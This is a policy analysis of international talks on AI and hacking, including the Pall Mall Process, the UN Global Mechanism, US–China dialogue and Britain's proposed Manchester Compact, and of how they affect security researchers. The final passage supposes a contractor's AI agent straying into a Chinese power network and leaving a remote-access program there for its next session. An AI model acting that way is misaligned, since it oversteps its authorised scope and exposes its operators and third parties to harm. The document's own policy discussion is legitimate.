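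Voluntary peer visits would be easier to start because they don't require a treaty. France and Germany have hosted such visits for biological research, and public AI testing centres could invite one another in the same way. Visiting experts would see how their counterparts isolate an AI agent and who may use it. The visits would build confidence mainly between governments that already trust each other, and a host with a second, secret facility would not disclose it.

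Two of the chemical rules would harm defenders if a treaty copied them. One requires 180 days' notice before a new site opens. Open-weight models took only slightly longer than that to catch up with the best closed ones in 2026, so the facility could open just as criminals got an equally capable model. The other rule gives protective work no exemption for small projects, so under such a treaty a student would have to register before testing an image parser on a laptop.

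Inspectors can account for sarin by measuring quantities, but this method does not work for software. If a laboratory declares one offensive model, copies it to three test machines and later deletes those copies, inspectors can confirm that the three machines no longer hold the model. But copying does not change the original, so nothing in the laboratory would show that a fourth copy had left on a portable drive. A thief could also make thousands of copies from one stolen copy, whereas someone who steals 800 g of sarin cannot multiply it this way.

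### Counting computing power instead

Computing power is the closest thing AI has to a quantity that inspectors could measure, because chips are physical objects, a few companies make the most advanced ones, and large data centres need a lot of electricity. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A treaty could use a similar figure to decide which facilities states must declare, and inspectors could check a facility's reports against its chips and power use.

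But the figure is not a measure of purpose, because the same chips can train a model to write letters or to break into networks. A limit on training would therefore apply to every leading developer, including those whose models defenders use to find flaws.

The right threshold would also keep falling. Suppose a treaty sets it at 10²⁶ calculations because a dangerous model needs that many today. If better methods halve the requirement every year, an equally dangerous model will need only an eighth as many after three years, or 1.25 × 10²⁵, and its developer will not have to declare it. The members could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would make the treaty cover more harmless projects, and under a consensus rule one government could block it.

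A threshold on training also doesn't cover people who use a finished model, as AgentFlow's designers did to find flaws in Chrome. A limit on running models would be even harder to set. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's hardest network cost $168, so a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 attempts. A large data centre could run them alongside its ordinary work, and an inspector who checked only chips and electricity bills would be unlikely to notice.

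## International agreements on AI and cyber operations now being negotiated

Governments have only recently begun to discuss AI and hacking together, and no forum has yet agreed on a binding rule for attacks that AI agents carry out. Talks on biological weapons, by comparison, have gone on for decades without agreeing on inspections. The most detailed texts come from the Pall Mall Process, a British and French initiative on commercial hacking tools. Its code for governments often mentions security researchers but lets each country decide how to treat them. If governments go further, a ban on certain attacks would harm defenders much less than limits on research, and would be easier to verify.

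| Talks | What they cover | Who has to agree | What they offer defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pall Mall Process | The sale and use of commercial hacking tools | Any state that chooses to sign | A promise that each state will define legitimate security testing |
| UN Global Mechanism | How states behave in cyberspace | Every UN member | A voluntary norm that encourages people to report flaws |
| US–China talks | AI incidents and military uses of AI | The two governments | Nothing made public |
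| Manchester Compact | Human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use | Probably the members of the G20 | Nothing yet |

### Three texts on commercial hacking tools

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process at a London conference in February 2024 to address "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware, hackers for hire and the trade in exploits. The two governments had pushed for the 2013 Wassenaar controls for similar reasons, but this time they invited companies and campaigners as well as diplomats. The conference's declaration, which the British government published as *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), lists 26 states. It does not list China, Russia, India or Israel, where the spyware company NSO Group is based.

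The participants acknowledged that penetration testing, bug bounties, vulnerability reports and "good faith security research" can improve defences. Their working definitions help defenders more, by excluding much of this work. Hacking as a service "does not include consensual access, such as security testing", and the exploit market does not include payments for research "to enable cyber defence". The owner's consent therefore matters, unlike under the Wassenaar definition of intrusion software. The definitions cover someone who sells an exploit for the parser flaw to a spyware company, but not a defender who reports the flaw to the parser's maintainer. However, they are only illustrative and not binding.

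In April 2025 the process produced a code for governments, *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which 27 countries have since signed. It is also voluntary, but it treats testers differently, listing penetration testing and red teaming as examples of legitimate uses of intrusion capabilities and leaving each state to define what counts as legitimate. Testers whose work falls within the definition of these capabilities therefore depend on their own government's policy, whereas they would need nobody's approval if the definition excluded them.

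| Subject | What the signatories intend to do | What it could mean for a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Limit each licence to a specific user and purpose, but not "hinder legitimate cybersecurity activity" | A good argument to put to a licensing officer, but no deadline for an answer |
| Legitimate use | Write policies on testing and research, "aligned to existing protections or safeguards for cybersecurity researchers" | Little help in a country that has no such protections |
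| Professional standards | Explore ways to make standards for independent researchers "coherent internationally" | A possible first step towards an exemption that works across borders |
| Government contractors | Explore "controls for researchers contracting with Governments" | Possible limits on a consultant's other work |
| Lawsuits | Look for ways to protect threat researchers from "intimidatory litigation" | Help for people who expose spyware, though perhaps not for people who find flaws |

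The Hacking Policy Council, a lobby group for security companies and researchers, takes some of the credit for this wording. In an article for its parent organisation, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, it warns that the references to controls on researchers could lead to restrictive licensing. The passage on controls covers only researchers with government contracts, and the next passage says that measures against misuse should not affect legitimate security work. But many consultants have government clients, so a badly drafted control could still affect many people.

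The council also complains that governments need not tell a software maker when they buy or exploit an unknown flaw. Suppose a broker sells the parser exploit to a government that has signed the code. That government should have a process for deciding how to handle flaws it discovers, but it may decide to keep this one for spying. The maintainer in Prague would then not learn of the flaw, and every program that uses the library would stay open to attack.

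### The guidelines for companies

Fourteen governments, including the United States, Germany and Japan, endorsed a third text, this one for industry, on 11 November 2026. They made up fewer than a third of the 43 countries at the conference, according to Martin (2026) in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*. Under the text, companies that develop, sell or finance hacking tools should vet their customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. It sets no penalties, so any pressure to comply will have to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export.

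The guidelines also recommend continuously monitoring who can use a tool (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). For a company that sells an AI agent for writing exploits, following these guidelines would be much like the vetting that OpenAI and Anthropic already do. The guidelines would suit a student who publishes a free harness much less well, because the student has no customer list and no support to withdraw.

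It is unclear whether the student belongs to this industry. When the organisers consulted on the guidelines, they invited "vulnerability researchers, exploit developers, and other stakeholders within the offensive cyber sector", according to techUK (2025), a British trade association. The French foreign ministry says the guidelines do not challenge uses that states consider legitimate, including cybersecurity, so each state again decides which uses are legitimate.

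Alexandra Paulus, a German researcher who took part in the 2025 conference, told The Record that "You can’t slap the same rules on spyware vendors as on exploit brokers". A penetration tester differs even more from either. Paulus also wondered whether dividing companies into responsible and irresponsible ones would drive some of them underground. Evan Dornbush, a former exploit broker, was more hopeful. He told CyberScoop that governments don't want to treat private researchers as villains because they need them to supply offensive capabilities. That need protects people whose work governments want to buy, but not necessarily people who report flaws for free.

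Human rights groups wanted stronger guidelines. Access Now had asked for mandatory kill switches, which would let a seller disable spyware after discovering abuse. This would help a dissident with an infected phone. In a defender's tool, the same switch would let the seller, or a government that pressured the seller, stop the defender's work during an attack. The June shutdown of two Anthropic models showed that this can happen. A kill switch would also do little in open-source software, because users could remove it.

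Nobody can yet say whether the Pall Mall texts have helped or hurt defensive work. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, told Starks that countries are taking steps at home but that there is no clear way to track them. Although Britain leads the process with France, it still had no statutory defence for its own security researchers in December 2026, twenty months after the code.

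The code's signatories expected AI to help defenders detect and respond to attacks, but also to make intrusion tools more widely available and harder to monitor. None of their commitments is specific to AI. AI was a main topic at the November conference, and the participants plan to keep working on it.

### The UN's permanent forum

A UN working group on cyber security ended in July 2025, and its members replaced it with a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. *UN Norms*, a commentary by James Lewis of the US think tank CSIS for the British defence institute RUSI, describes the new body. The Mechanism will hold a full meeting every year and has two smaller groups, one on threats, norms and law and one on helping countries build their defences. It decides by consensus and starts from 11 voluntary norms that an earlier group agreed in 2015.

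Two of those norms are relevant to research. States should try to prevent the spread of "malicious" tools and techniques, and they should encourage people to report vulnerabilities. Neither norm exempts researchers. A government that regards every working exploit as malicious could cite the first norm against a defender. The defender could cite the second in reply, but the Mechanism has no judge to settle the dispute. China could cite both norms to defend its 2021 regulation, which restricts attack tools and requires prompt repairs.

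The larger dispute is about what the Mechanism may discuss. Earlier UN groups left out espionage and dealt with offensive operations only in general terms. Russia and China argued that referring directly to the laws of war would legitimise fighting in cyberspace. Lewis notes that some Western governments didn't mind the deadlock, because it left them free to act. He wants the Mechanism to discuss espionage and offensive operations, and to update the norms, which predate today's AI. He fears that it will otherwise resemble the UN's committee on outer space, which he calls famous for inaction.

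Governments also disagree about who may attend the talks. Organisations already accredited by the UN's Economic and Social Council can attend, but any state can block any other group without giving a reason. Participants told Lewis that the groups admitted tend to work on human rights or development. China and Russia are especially opposed to companies and non-profits taking part.

Lewis has doubts about wide participation, because states with advanced capabilities will not discuss them in front of outsiders. He is probably right about espionage, but diplomats who write a norm on exploits without consulting the people who develop them risk repeating the Wassenaar mistake of 2013, which took four years and the help of outside experts to correct.

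### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The results of the November meeting in Shenzhen are less clear. President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contains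 that agreement.

The firmest result is a channel for communication, and the most ambitious one is known only from one official's description. None of these points concerns security research. A channel for discussing incidents could still help defenders, because an American tester whose AI agent strays into a Chinese network would want someone to explain the mistake quickly.

In 2015 the United States and China made a more specific promise, agreeing not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help their own companies, and the G20 endorsed the idea. Chinese hackers resumed the thefts within months, according to Lewis. Both governments accepted spying on companies for national security, but China thought this included stealing technology to build up its industry. The phrase "joint guardrails" leaves far more room for such misunderstandings.

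### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and Brazil, so a compact could reach governments that have stayed out of the Pall Mall Process.

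The effect on defenders depends on the drafting. A provision for independent checks could give outside researchers grounds for seeking to test the strongest models, or it could cover only government institutes. A duty to disclose risks could mean publishing test results. It could also mean giving governments lists of unpatched flaws, with the same danger of theft and misuse as China's reporting rule.

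Rules on human oversight need the most careful wording. If an agent issues 3,000 commands during a penetration test and a person takes 20 seconds to read and approve each one, approval would take almost 17 hours, and the tester would probably stop reading long before the end. If the person approves only the list of targets and the limits on what the agent may do, approval takes a few minutes, but the agent chooses its own steps. Both arrangements could count as human control, but requiring the first would make agents nearly useless for defence, and criminals would ignore the requirement.

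Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British researchers hoping such a bill will give them access to models may therefore have to wait for the G20.

### The Paris Peace Forum's two papers

The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that brings governments and other organisations together, published two proposals in July 2026. Neither would impose any controls, so neither needs an exemption for defenders.

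*Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (Paris Peace Forum, 2026) argues that governments know much more about what models can do in tests than about what attackers achieve with them. A model's developer sees an attacker's prompts but rarely the break-in that follows. Network security companies see the traffic, and makers of security software see what happens on the victim's machine, but neither can usually tell whether the attacker used AI. The developer of an open-weight model sees almost nothing once people have downloaded it. There is also no agreed standard for labelling an incident as AI-related.

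The Forum proposes a yearly AI-Cyber Threat Index that would combine information companies and agencies already publish or choose to share. The Forum plans to publish the first edition in November 2026 and to brief the UN's Global Mechanism and the G20 on the results. Better evidence would help governments write narrower rules. However, a penetration tester's prompts look much like a criminal's, and if developers counted both as misuse, the index would strengthen the case for refusing defenders' requests.

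The second paper, the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), draws on a consultation with researchers and funders in ten countries. Independent researchers can test the strongest models only on terms that the developers set and can withdraw. Some jurisdictions are starting to compel access, but only for regulators and the evaluators they appoint. Funding is slow. An American philanthropy representative said that getting from a call for proposals to payment takes about five months at best. In only three months, testers had cut their estimate of the doubling time for models' hacking skills from eight months to 4.7.

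The Forum wants researchers and funders to agree on a joint list of priorities. Its partner on the paper, the French AI safety centre CeSIA, works in this field and could gain from more funding for it. But the paper's complaint about access matches what defenders outside the companies' vetting programmes have found.

The paper also describes a European Commission plan from July 2026 for "structured access" to advanced AI, including contingency measures in case someone restricts or withdraws a model, a problem European defenders had faced in June. The Commission had not decided whether its plans would support independent researchers or only regulators and companies.

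### Why governments resist binding rules

Russia first proposed a binding cyber agreement at the UN in 1998. Lewis thinks one is even less likely now.

Verification is the most familiar obstacle. Lewis calls inspection by an outside body "technically difficult and politically unacceptable". Arms-control treaties relied on limits that inspectors could check by counting and on advance notice of troop movements, but cyber operations depend on secrecy and surprise. He points to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding agreement, as a possible model. Its members watched for violations with their own intelligence services and rarely found any. But they shared a view of the danger, and the United States, Russia and China do not.

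Intelligence agencies also object because they need unpatched flaws to spy. Perhaps fifty countries now have offensive capabilities, and no major power will give them up. An agreement could leave espionage alone and forbid only disruption, much as the 2015 deal forbade only commercial theft. That would be easier to agree on, but the access a spy uses to read a power company's files may also let a saboteur switch off the power.

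Each side also fears keeping its promise while the other breaks it. The United States suspected that Russia's 1998 proposal was meant to hold back a more advanced rival, and Lewis agrees that it was. Private hackers add to the problem. In 2015, the Chinese government was unable or unwilling to control its own. Supporters of norms reply that a promise is useful even if broken, because it gives other governments an agreed reason to respond. Lewis makes a modest version of this argument and admits that states often break the existing norms.

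No cyberattack has frightened leaders the way the Cuban Missile Crisis did before the nuclear treaties. AI may be changing this, since the American and Chinese presidents now discuss it in person. The Paris Peace Forum points out that AI's hacking skills change within weeks while diplomacy takes years, so a rule tied to a particular skill level could be obsolete before anyone signs it.

### Banning attacks or banning research

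Lewis suggests a norm against states placing malware on another country's infrastructure in peacetime so they can disrupt it later. The United States and China could also try a narrower ban on attacks on critical infrastructure that an AI agent carries out without human approval. Both rules would limit operations, but a government worried about the spread of offensive agents might prefer to limit research by forbidding people to build them.

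| Rule | Where the evidence is | What somebody has to show | Burden on defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No malware on foreign infrastructure for later disruption | On the victim's machines | Who put it there, and that it was for disruption | Small |
| No AI attack on infrastructure without human approval | On the victim's machines and in the attacker's records | The attacker's identity, and that no human approved the attack | Small, if tests with the owner's consent are exempt |
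| No building of offensive agents | In laboratories, offices and homes everywhere | What each model and harness is for | Heavy, because exploit testing would stop |

If a rule limits acts rather than research, the victim can do much of the checking. If a Brazilian power company finds a hidden program in its control system, its engineers can examine it without access to anyone else's laboratory. They may still be unable to prove which country put it there or whether it was meant for sabotage or spying. Checking compliance with a limit on research would require governments to open their cyber agencies to foreign inspectors, who would still miss the harnesses that people build at home.

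The ban on autonomous attacks is harder to check than Lewis's norm, because the proof that no human approved an attack would be in the attacker's own records. As the Paris Peace Forum's paper shows, investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI at all. It makes little difference to victims who or what ordered an attack, so a ban on disruption by any method would protect more people and require less proof. The narrower ban may still be easier to negotiate, since the two governments could still carry out any operation their own officers approve.

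Both rules on acts would bind only states, so criminals would remain a matter for the police and the cybercrime treaties. A limit on research is meant to provide protection earlier, but it can't provide much while anyone can download a capable model.

Lewis's wording also helps defenders because it needs no exemption for research. A tester working with the owner's permission isn't storing malware for later disruption. But if an American government contractor's agent entered a Chinese power company's network by mistake and left a remote-access program there for its next session, the program would look like preparation for an attack to the Chinese engineers who found it. The contractor's best evidence otherwise would be the client's contract and the agent's log, which could be sent to Beijing through the incident channel announced in September.
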